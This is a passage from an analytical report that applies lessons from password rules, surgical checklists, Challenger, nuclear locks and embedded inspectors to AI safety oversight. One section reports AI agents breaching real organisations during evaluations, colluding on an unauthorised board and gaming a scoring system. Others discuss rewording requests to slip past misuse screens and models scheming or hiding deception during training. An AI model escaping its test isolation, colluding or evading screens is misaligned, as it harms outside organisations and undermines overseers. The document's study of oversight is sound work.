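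The rules also clashed with how people worked. The technology company gave everyone an individual password, partly so that it could trace who had done what, but teams that shared their work wanted shared passwords. The one user who realised that the company could track him used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions, so that they would get the blame for any problem.

Users also understood only part of the problem. They knew how the rules affected their working day, which the security staff did not, but they lacked the staff's knowledge of password-cracking software. One thought a stranger was unlikely to guess his wife's maiden name, and many assumed that attackers would not bother with someone unimportant. Adams and Sasse blamed poor communication between users and security staff.

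Later research found side effects beyond the login itself. In a 2014 diary study for NIST, also described on Bentham's Gaze, participants recorded having to prove their identity an average of 23 times in 24 hours. Some saved up tasks that needed a login and did them together, which delayed colleagues who were waiting for the results. Others returned their work laptops and stopped logging in from home. Without studying users, an analyst could perhaps have predicted that they would be annoyed, but would probably not have predicted that some would return their laptops.

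### Why NIST changed its mind

Researchers could test Burr's estimates properly only after thieves had posted huge collections of stolen passwords online. In *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies* (2010), Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues ran cracking software against several such collections, the largest with more than 32 million passwords. NIST's measure implied that the number of cracked passwords would rise in proportion to the number of guesses. It did not, because many people choose the same few passwords, and attackers try those first. Weir and colleagues acknowledged that none of their collections came from company logins, where people may choose more carefully.

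NIST's current guidance on the *Strength of Passwords* gives the example of someone who would have chosen "password" and is likely to pick "Password1!" when a site requires a capital, a number and a symbol. Burr's method, without the dictionary check, gives that ten-character password a score of 27 bits, equivalent to a random choice among 134 million, although an attacker would probably try it in the first few minutes.

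In June 2017 NIST advised services not to require mixtures of characters or regular password changes. Services must instead compare new passwords with a list of common or stolen ones, and force a change if there is evidence of a breach. Paul Grassi, who led the revision, had expected a light edit, but his group started from scratch. Burr told the Journal, "Much of what I did I now regret." Grassi was kinder, noting that Burr's document had lasted for 10 to 15 years. It had also recommended checking passwords against a dictionary, an early form of the comparison NIST now requires.

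NIST has since made the advice stricter. In *NIST Recommends Some Common-Sense Password Rules*, Schneier quotes wording that services "shall not" impose either of the old rules. The 2017 wording was "should not". NIST finished the new edition in July 2025, 26 years after Adams and Sasse published their findings. The revision took almost four years, with two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments.

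### The surgical checklist

A measure that works among volunteers can also lose its benefit when everyone adopts it. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues published *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, a study of eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell by almost half when surgical teams paused to confirm points such as the patient's identity and allergies before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the room.

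Ontario then pressed all its hospitals to adopt a checklist and made them report publicly on its use. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals before adoption with a similar number afterwards, and found no statistically significant improvement.

| Study | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
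|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, 8 hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues, 101 hospitals | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Ontario's hospitals may have had less to gain. In the 2009 study, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the four hospitals in poorer countries, but only from 0.9% to 0.6% at the four in richer ones, a drop that could have been due to chance. The original study may also have exaggerated the benefit, because it had no comparison hospitals and staff knew that researchers were watching them.

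The surgeon Lucian Leape suspected that Ontario's hospitals used the surgical checklist less than they reported. They reported almost complete compliance, but a nurse can tick the boxes while the surgeon is already at work, and Leape argued that teams need time, training and local adaptation to use a checklist properly. The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so they rule out a halving but not a smaller, useful reduction.

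This is an inference, but the same thing could easily happen to an AI safety review that works well at a company whose staff believe in it. Once a law requires the review everywhere, a regulator may receive completed forms from companies where nobody held the discussion the forms describe.

### A screen for rare misuse

An analyst can foresee some side effects with arithmetic alone, such as false alarms from a screen that sounds highly accurate. Suppose an AI company receives a million requests, 10 of them malicious. Its screen catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest, a higher rate than Anthropic measured for its newer general classifier. The screen will flag about 10 malicious requests and 4,000 legitimate ones, so only about one flag in 400 is correct.

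Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matters.

| Assumption changed | Malicious requests flagged | Legitimate requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 4,000 | 1 in 405 |
| Screen catches every malicious request | 10 | 4,000 | 1 in 401 |
| Wrong flags fall to 0.2% | 9.9 | 2,000 | 1 in 203 |
| 1,000 requests are malicious | 990 | 3,996 | 1 in 5 |

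The proportion depends mostly on how rare misuse is and how often the screen wrongly flags harmless requests, so catching more of the attackers hardly changes it. The company may still decide that stopping one biological attack is worth 4,000 refusals.

The reactions of the people involved are harder to calculate. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, the 4,010 flags will take about 334 hours, or two people's work for a month. After hundreds of false alarms in a row, those two may start clearing flags without reading them. Legitimate biologists may reword their questions, and so teach one another how to get past the screen. They may instead switch to a model with weaker safeguards, and attackers can use either workaround too.

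A second automated screen would help, but probably less than multiplying the two error rates would suggest. If its errors were independent of the first screen's and equally rare, only 16 of the 4,000 wrongly flagged requests would fail both. But a vaccine question that resembles a dangerous request will often trigger both screens. If the second screen cleared only 90% of the wrong flags, 400 would remain.

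Security staff have run into this problem before. Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher whose work Bentham's Gaze describes, argued that users are often rational to ignore security advice, because everyone has to follow it while only a few would have suffered the harm it prevents. Suppose a million people each spend 10 seconds a day on a precaution that protects 100 of them each year. Together they spend about a million hours a year, so the precaution saves time only if each victim would have lost more than about 10,000 hours on average.

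### When the evaluation does the harm

In 2026, tests meant to make AI safer harmed outsiders. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, in incidents going back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the test environments were misconfigured, and a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems.

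OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI says it discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. Hugging Face had made the attack public four days earlier. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring system worked.

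A test of hacking ability has to give a capable model realistic tools and targets. If the test's isolation fails, the model can use those tools on real systems, and a more realistic test makes the failure more dangerous. An analyst recommending more evaluations would naturally count staff time and computing, but might not think of damage to a company outside the test.

Before such a test began, a network engineer could have tried to reach the public internet from inside the test environment and checked that the names and addresses of its fictional targets did not belong to anyone. She would probably also have asked who was watching overnight, who had the authority to stop the run and how quickly an alarm would reach them. None of these checks requires a theory about the model's goals, since a blocked connection stops the model whatever its goals are.

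Such a review would have been less likely to predict that hundreds of agents would cooperate, since few people had seen that before. Both companies employ people who know how to isolate a network, so a lack of expertise was not the obvious cause. Somebody has to give those people the time and authority to inspect each test, and to inspect it again whenever its configuration changes.

### Side effects that analysts foresaw

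Analysts have predicted some of these problems well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, warned that AI systems might exploit flaws in the way people score them. A decade later, METR's account of the Hugging Face agents fits that concern. Like Burr's prediction about punctuation, the paper's warning identified the kind of behaviour but could not show when it would occur or how much damage it would do.

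The psychologist Gary Klein proposed the pre-mortem as a way to find more of the problems in a plan. Before a project starts, its members imagine that it has already failed and write down why. Klein based the method partly on a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people gave longer and more concrete explanations for events when they were told the events had definitely happened. The study did not test whether the explanations were correct. A pre-mortem can therefore help a team list more possible side effects, but it draws only on what the participants know. Before a cybersecurity evaluation, for example, a team with a network engineer would probably mention a faulty firewall sooner than a team of policy researchers would.

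Analogies can also suggest which side effects to look for. The history of password rules gives an analyst reason to expect that people will comply with an AI rule in whatever way takes the least effort. The Ontario study gives reason to expect that they may also report more compliance than there is. But an analogy can mislead when conditions have changed. Regular password changes may have suited an isolated mainframe in the 1970s, and organisations kept requiring them long after their computers had joined a network.

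Only a trial can measure how large a side effect is, and the trial may need to be large. If a safeguard causes serious trouble once in 10,000 uses, a trial with 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999^1,000). A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 30,000 uses. The trial also needs to last long enough. A two-month trial of 90-day password changes would have ended before anyone had to choose a second password. Finally, the participants need to resemble the people who will later have to comply, which was doubtful when a checklist moved from eight hospitals in a research project to a whole province.

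Some side effects take longer to appear, so someone has to keep counting them after a measure takes effect. Anthropic could see how often its biology classifier sent users to a weaker model, and it replaced the classifier within months. NIST had no similar count of the side effects of its password character rule, and it took 13 years to withdraw the rule.

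## Where practitioners misjudge their own field

People who run a system are usually the first to see its side effects, but they do not always recognise them as a problem. They may profit from the practice that causes the problem, have lived with a fault for so long that it seems normal, or see only the part of the system they work on. Even without these obstacles, they can misjudge their own work because they never learn how another approach would have worked.

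### A stake in the answer

Companies often exaggerate what a proposed rule would cost them, partly as a tactic. But people with different financial interests can also sincerely disagree. A 1990 study by Bruce Hillman and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* compared American doctors who took X-rays or ultrasound images in their own offices and charged for them with doctors who sent patients to a radiologist. For the same kinds of complaint, such as low back pain, the doctors who did their own imaging ordered it at least four times as often.

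This does not prove that money changed their minds. A doctor who already believed in imaging would be more likely to buy the equipment, and a machine in the next room is convenient to use. But equally qualified doctors would probably have given a health official very different answers about how often patients with back pain need an X-ray, and all of them might have been sincere.

Staff at AI companies often own shares in their employer, which gives them an incentive to believe a model is ready for release. A team whose budget depends on a safeguard also has an incentive to believe the safeguard is necessary.

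### How much faster AI makes programmers

Self-interest explains little of practitioners' best-measured error about AI tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, run for METR, with 16 programmers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

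The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing the tasks, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

Becker and colleagues also described the study in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The table shows what each forecast implies for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

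| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

All four estimates were too low, and the outsiders' were further off than the developers'. The measurement is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 102 to 139 minutes, but every estimate falls well below that range.

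The developers could generally tell which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect correlation). They had probably learned this from years of finishing tasks. But developers rarely do the same task both with and without AI, so ordinary work gives them little feedback on how AI affects the time a task takes. Some also said that AI made the work take less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter.

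The slowdown finding is now out of date. Even at the time, METR (2025) considered the finding that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" much more robust than the claim that AI slows developers down. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February METR (2026) estimated that AI had reduced completion times by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero.

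METR's researchers consider the new data unreliable and think it probably understates how much AI speeds developers up. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. The researchers think AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but could not tell by how much.

Self-reports have meanwhile become much more optimistic. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimate of how much AI increased the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data display in one hour that would have taken ten hours by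 hand. If she would not have built it without AI, she has gained much less than nine hours.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They may have been more cautious because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may do different work. The researchers also looked at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. They could see public output from two of the seven and were confident that both had overstated their gains.

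These errors matter for any safety measure that depends on how much AI accelerates AI research, because staff surveys are an inexpensive way to measure that acceleration. METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than the people doing the work. The survey did not test whether they are, and a manager who has paid for AI tools also has a stake in the answer. Companies can also understate the acceleration, as reviewers found in one company's report.

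### Getting used to a warning

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. Engineers had known since the second shuttle flight, in 1981, that the gas could damage these rings.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's records of the booster joint that failed on Challenger for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find that they broke them to keep to the schedule. The design allowed for no damage to the O-rings that sealed the joint, so engineers investigated when one was first damaged. They found that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with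 worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this gradual process the normalisation of deviance.

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching because the forecast was much colder than for any earlier flight. They could not prove that cold caused the damage they had found in the boosters' seals, since they had seen it on one of the warmest flights as well as the coldest. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

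The engineers had compared only the flights with damaged rings. When the presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage, the link between cold and damage became obvious. By the commission's count, all four flights with a joint temperature of 63°F (17°C) or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above. A statistician who knew nothing about rockets could have made the same comparison, given the data.

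The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan put too much weight on culture and too little on power. On his reading, engineers who understood the danger tried to stop the launch and managers overruled them, which makes Challenger a case of ignoring practitioners. Vaughan replied to this kind of account that the managers demanded numerical evidence, as the group always had. Her explanation fits the years of accepted damage better than the final evening, when the people closest to the joint were alarmed.

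Normalisation of deviance is also easier to identify after an accident than before one. Organisations accept many anomalies that never hurt anyone, and Vaughan's theory gives them no way to pick out the dangerous ones. The theory gained support in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry after a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing. NASA had grown used to foam striking the shuttle, and the investigators drew an explicit parallel with Challenger. But both accidents happened at NASA, so they are little evidence of how common the pattern is elsewhere.

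Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The managers' confidence fits MacKenzie's certainty trough, since they were committed to the shuttle but further from the engineering.

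Habituation could plausibly occur in AI work too, though this is an inference. Suppose a company's AI agents occasionally use a file or a network connection without permission, and no harm results. After 50 such episodes, staff may treat the next one as routine, even if it is slightly more serious than the first. Someone from another team who read all 50 reports in one afternoon would be more likely to notice the trend.

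### Bomber bases and the view from one department

In the early 1950s, the US Air Force planned to fight a nuclear war largely from overseas. Most of its bombers would spend peacetime at 30 bases in the United States, then move to about 70 bases abroad when a war began. In 1951 the Air Staff, the service's headquarters staff, asked RAND, which then worked mainly for the Air Force, questions about this force. According to RAND, the work sped up in 1952 at the request of General Hoyt Vandenberg, the chief of staff, and the team finished the first phase in 1953.

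In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues compared possible systems of bases by considering four distances together: from each base to its targets, to the best entry points through Soviet defences, to its source of supplies, and to the places from which Soviet forces could attack it. Bombers based near their targets need less range, which makes them cheaper, but enemy bombers can reach their base more easily.

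In this comparison, the system the Air Force had planned did worst. Wohlstetter and colleagues expected most of its bombers to suffer serious damage on the ground. Keeping the bombers in the United States and refuelling them in the air would protect them better, but would cost so much that the force would have much less striking power. The team recommended basing the bombers in the United States and landing them overseas only briefly to refuel.

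An officer in charge of fuel, construction or air defence would have known more about that subject than RAND did, but he would have had less reason to calculate how a choice in his department changed the costs and risks in all the others. This probably explains much of RAND's advantage.

The team still depended on the Air Force for its information. Albert Wohlstetter thanked officers on the Air Staff and at Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers, and the analysis started from the Air Force's own programme for 1956. RAND's *A Little Answer and Some Big Questions for the Target Systems Analysis* (1952) came with a list of the command's existing and planned overseas bases. RAND's retrospective (1996) describes staff visiting depots and flight lines over the following decades, and credits RAND's early successes to the trust and access the Air Force gave it.

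*Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1952) acknowledged that the Air Force also gave great weight to how a campaign would develop over time, which most of RAND's formal analyses had left out. A force based overseas might fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force flying from the United States. At that rate, 400 bombers overseas could do the work of 1,000 at home. But if the bombers at home were safe and an attack destroyed more than 60% of those overseas, the advantage would disappear. Deciding where to base the bombers therefore required combining the Air Force's point about timing with RAND's estimate of vulnerability.

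Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that Air Force plans were already moving towards the system they preferred, and that some medium bombers had begun to use overseas bases for refuelling, so the study was not simply a case of civilians correcting generals. No war ever tested their estimates. Wohlstetter's own view was limited too. After General Dale Smith defended overseas bases against one of Wohlstetter's later articles, Wohlstetter replied in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* that he had dealt only with their role in supporting the nuclear deterrent, and not with their other military, political and economic roles.

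### Locks on nuclear weapons

Outsiders also pressed for locks on American nuclear weapons, over the military's objections. In 1958 Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, wrote a report with colleagues on the risk of accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosions, and suggested coded locks among other precautions. In late 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in Europe, where allied aircraft stood ready with American bombs. They concluded that the United States did not adequately control these weapons. In June 1962 President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered locks for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. The devices, later called permissive action links, prevent a weapon from working until someone enters the right code.

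Official documents support that outline, but some of the best-known details come from memory. The physicist Harold Agnew, who accompanied the committee, later described a lone young American sentry with a rifle guarding aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs. That scene rests mainly on his word, though he may well have remembered it accurately, and the committee's concern about weak control is documented.

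Peter Stein and Peter Feaver's *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987) describes the military's resistance to coded locks on nuclear weapons. Commanders worried that a lock might fail, or that the code might not reach them in the chaos of war. These concerns were reasonable, because commanders knew how unreliable equipment and communications could be. A nuclear weapon must work whenever the president orders its use and never otherwise, and a lock that helps with the second requirement can interfere with the first. The officers practised launching on command all the time, but had no experience of an unauthorised explosion because none had happened. Navy missile submarines went without such locks until the 1990s.

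The most famous story about the resistance comes from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer. He wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlocking codes to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the missiles' operators got round the safeguard much as office workers got round password rules.

Engineers at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, designed the locks, so outsiders were only partly responsible for them. Sociologists and members of Congress could see that the weapons needed better control, but they needed weapons engineers to show that a lock was technically possible.

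### What AI researchers expect from automated research

When AI specialists disagree about their own field, an analyst cannot simply defer to them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited to discuss AI systems that do AI research. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier developers, four had done so previously, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits.

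Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they disagreed about how close it was. Most of those at frontier developers saw a fairly clear path to it through gradual improvements. Academics' views varied more, and several expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because even experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance.

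Both groups had explanations for the difference. A former company researcher said people inside the companies had watched AI improve and earlier objections fail. Company staff also said their employers encouraged discussion of these scenarios. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said raising the subject could make a researcher look like a crackpot. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies have an incentive to exaggerate their progress to investors. People who already believed in rapid progress were also more likely to take jobs at the companies.

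So the company researchers had better access to the evidence, but they also had a stake in what it showed and colleagues who mostly agreed with them. The interviews cannot show which group was right. A few months later, METR had trouble finding developers willing to work without AI, which suggests that AI was advancing quickly in programming. This is much weaker evidence about AI's ability to choose good research questions, which many participants expected to be harder to automate.

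The participants were divided over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. One said the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger people care about. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or worried about setting the limit too early or too late. On this point the interviews match experience, since Anthropic had similar difficulties with its capability thresholds.

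Many of those who doubted red lines preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far AI research had been automated and more outside visibility of models that companies use only internally. The paper's abstract claims that almost all participants favoured such measures, but its results section reports only five who clearly preferred them to rigid thresholds. Some of the five raised the idea without being asked, so other participants may have agreed but never mentioned it. The sample was not random, and one author, working alone, developed the categories for the answers. The paper is good evidence of which arguments researchers make, but not of how many researchers accept each one.

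### When practice improves judgement

Psychologists have studied when experience improves judgement. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition served them well. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they reported that they had expected to disagree but largely agreed. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions develops only under particular conditions.

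Kahneman and Klein name two conditions for reliable intuitive judgment. The environment must be regular enough for observable signs to indicate what will happen, and people must have a chance to learn those signs through long practice and quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did, and researchers who questioned them about specific cases found signs that had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

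Long-term political forecasting meets neither condition, and experienced forecasters did no better at it than newspaper readers. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, which spread the disease he was predicting. The shuttle's safe landings misled NASA in a milder way, since each one seemed to confirm that the damaged rings were acceptable.

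Professionals are usually expert in only some of their tasks. Auditors may be skilled at checking accounts but much worse at spotting fraud. Neither professionals nor the people they advise can easily tell which tasks the expertise covers, and a professional's confidence is a poor guide. An AI engineer who reliably predicts how long a software change will take may sound equally sure about whether terrorists will misuse a model.

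Frontier AI meets the two conditions for some judgements but not others. No one appears to have tested this directly, so the table is an inference from how the work is done.

| Judgement by a developer's staff | When they learn the answer | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a safeguard slows the service | Within hours | Unusual traffic that day |
| Which harmless requests it blocks | Within days, if someone reviews refusals | Users who leave without complaining |
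| Which dangerous requests it misses | Often never | Silence that looks like success |
| What the next model will be able to do | Within months | Changes in how the company trains it |
| How competitors will respond to a law | After years | Other events in the same period |

Staff who make the first two judgements should become good at them. The third resembles the typhoid case because a screen raises no alarm when it misses an attack, and the team may take the lack of alarms as proof that the screen works. For the last two, experience may increase a practitioner's confidence faster than their accuracy.

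When cues are weak, simple statistical formulas often predict better than experienced practitioners. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with such formulas. The formulas were more accurate in about half the studies and the experts in eight, with no difference in the rest. But a formula needs many similar cases, a measurable outcome and stable conditions. An analyst could build one to predict which harmless requests a classifier will refuse, but not to predict a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

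Companies can create some of the missing feedback themselves. Suppose testers secretly send 1,000 dangerous requests through a screen each month, mixed in with ordinary traffic. If the screen catches 99% of them, the team will learn of about ten misses each month that it would otherwise never have noticed. After a year, the team should have a much better sense of what gets through, at least for the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

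## Embedding outside researchers in the organisations that do the work

Embedding means placing an outsider inside an organisation for weeks or longer, with access to its staff, systems and records. Analysts could see how the work is done, and could help practitioners see faults in it that they have stopped noticing. American regulators have stationed inspectors in nuclear plants and large banks for decades. AI companies began to invite evaluators in on similar terms only in 2026, so most of the evidence comes from other industries.

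### What an outsider can learn inside

An embedded analyst can read records that a company would not publish, such as refused queries and planned release dates, which outsiders have to guess at.

An embedded researcher can also ask the people she works beside small questions, such as why they ran the same test twice, and follow up on the answers. An analyst who writes to a company has to know what to ask for, and the company's lawyers may edit the reply. Being able to ask in person would help most with people like the TEA laser builders, who volunteered no information.

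Some constraints are never written down. Outsiders learned of the pressure Karnofsky had felt over Anthropic's capability thresholds only when he described it in 2026. An evaluator who attended the discussions might have noticed it earlier and read the company's risk assessments more cautiously.

Outsiders normally cannot see the training process either. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, argues that examining only the finished model will not reliably reveal scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. It wants third parties to study earlier versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how staff responded to warning signs. If a model behaved deceptively halfway through training but not at the end, its developers may have fixed the cause or taught the model to hide the behaviour. Someone who had followed the training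 would be better able to judge which.

### How the same access can mislead

The best-known danger is capture, in which an overseer drifts towards the interests or outlook of the organisation they oversee. This can happen without bribery, because an evaluator who spends every day with engineers hears their reasons for each decision but seldom hears from the people those decisions affect.

It is hard to tell whether an embedded researcher has learned from the host organisation or been captured by it. An analyst might think a 60-day safety review is practical, spend three months at an AI company and leave believing that it is not. She may have found out that the review needs specialists whom the company cannot spare, or she may have absorbed her colleagues' dislike of delays. Only a later trial of the review could show whether her judgement had improved.

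A second problem is that evaluators depend on the host company, which decides what they see and whether they may come back. An evaluation organisation that needs access for its next project has a reason to word its criticism gently. Confidentiality makes this worse, because researchers normally find one another's mistakes by checking the evidence, and an embedded evaluator may have promised not to publish it.

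### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and extended the practice after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Federal rules require a plant's owner to give inspectors free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. Industry fees cover most of the NRC's budget, but a plant cannot choose its inspectors or stop paying because it dislikes their findings. The NRC also limits how long an inspector can stay at one site.

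Even with this access, inspectors can miss a serious fault. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the high-pressure coolant. The US Government Accountability Office (2004) concluded that the NRC should have identified the problem. Its inspectors knew about several signs of a leak, including boric acid that clogged filters and air coolers, but did not recognise what these meant.

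The plant's owner shared the blame because it had given the NRC inaccurate information about the condition of the lid. But the inspectors had access to some of the evidence, and a corrosion specialist who visited for one day might have understood it better than a generalist who saw it every week. Davis-Besse is only one failure, however, and nobody can count the accidents that resident inspectors have prevented by noticing something small.

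### Resident examiners and the Beim report

Regulators station teams of examiners inside large American banks. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had done so little before the financial crisis. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) drew on interviews with New York Fed staff. They said supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and so looked less hard for problems and followed them up less forcefully. One person said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

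The interviewees also complained that they were afraid to contradict their superiors, and that the search for consensus weakened their findings before a bank heard them. Even an examiner who kept her distance from the bankers might therefore not get a warning past her managers. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up, even if some were disruptive.

His report does not prove that embedding causes capture, although it is often cited as if it did. He interviewed people at one institution after a disaster, when everyone knew that supervision had failed. He had no comparison group of examiners who worked from their own offices and visited the banks occasionally. Such examiners might have deferred just as much while knowing less.

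Carmen Segarra later made similar complaints. The New York Fed hired her in 2011, stationed her at Goldman Sachs and dismissed her after about seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that this was why it dismissed her, and a court threw out her lawsuit in 2014 without deciding what had happened.

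Having many embedded examiners does not guarantee good coverage either. In 2012 a JPMorgan trading unit lost more than $6 billion. The New York Times reported that about 110 examiners from two agencies worked inside the bank at the time, but none in that unit's offices.

### The audit trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on dependence comes from a randomised trial of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required certain factories to have annual environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

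The trial covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn about it.

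Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the trial does not show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal, and they are the hardest part to copy in AI. A second technician can re-measure a chimney's smoke, but a second evaluator cannot easily repeat a judgement about a company's research when the evidence is confidential. The auditors were also visitors rather than embedded staff. Even so, the trial gives a strong reason to worry when an AI company selects and pays the people who assess it.

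### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and reported their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If AI speeds up research a great deal, dangerous capabilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stressed that the project began well before the company's programme of embedded evaluators and was separate from it. But the project resembled embedding, because METR had long access to internal data and to the people who understood it.

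*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by thezvi, includes METR's account of that access at length (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR received test scores for unreleased models, figures for computing use in different areas of training, staff numbers, and internal surveys and documents. It also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff, with some particularly sensitive topics excluded. Anthropic refused a few requests for data.

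Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team frequently, collected data, did analysis and commented on drafts. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more than they did about measuring this acceleration. Their help must have saved METR from many mistakes, but the people whose work METR was assessing were also teaching it how to interpret the evidence.

The main estimate came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

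| Pace compared with the earlier period | Basis | Earlier progress matched in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Low end of METR's overall judgement | 16 months |
| 1.5 times | Low end of the index's confidence interval | 18 months |
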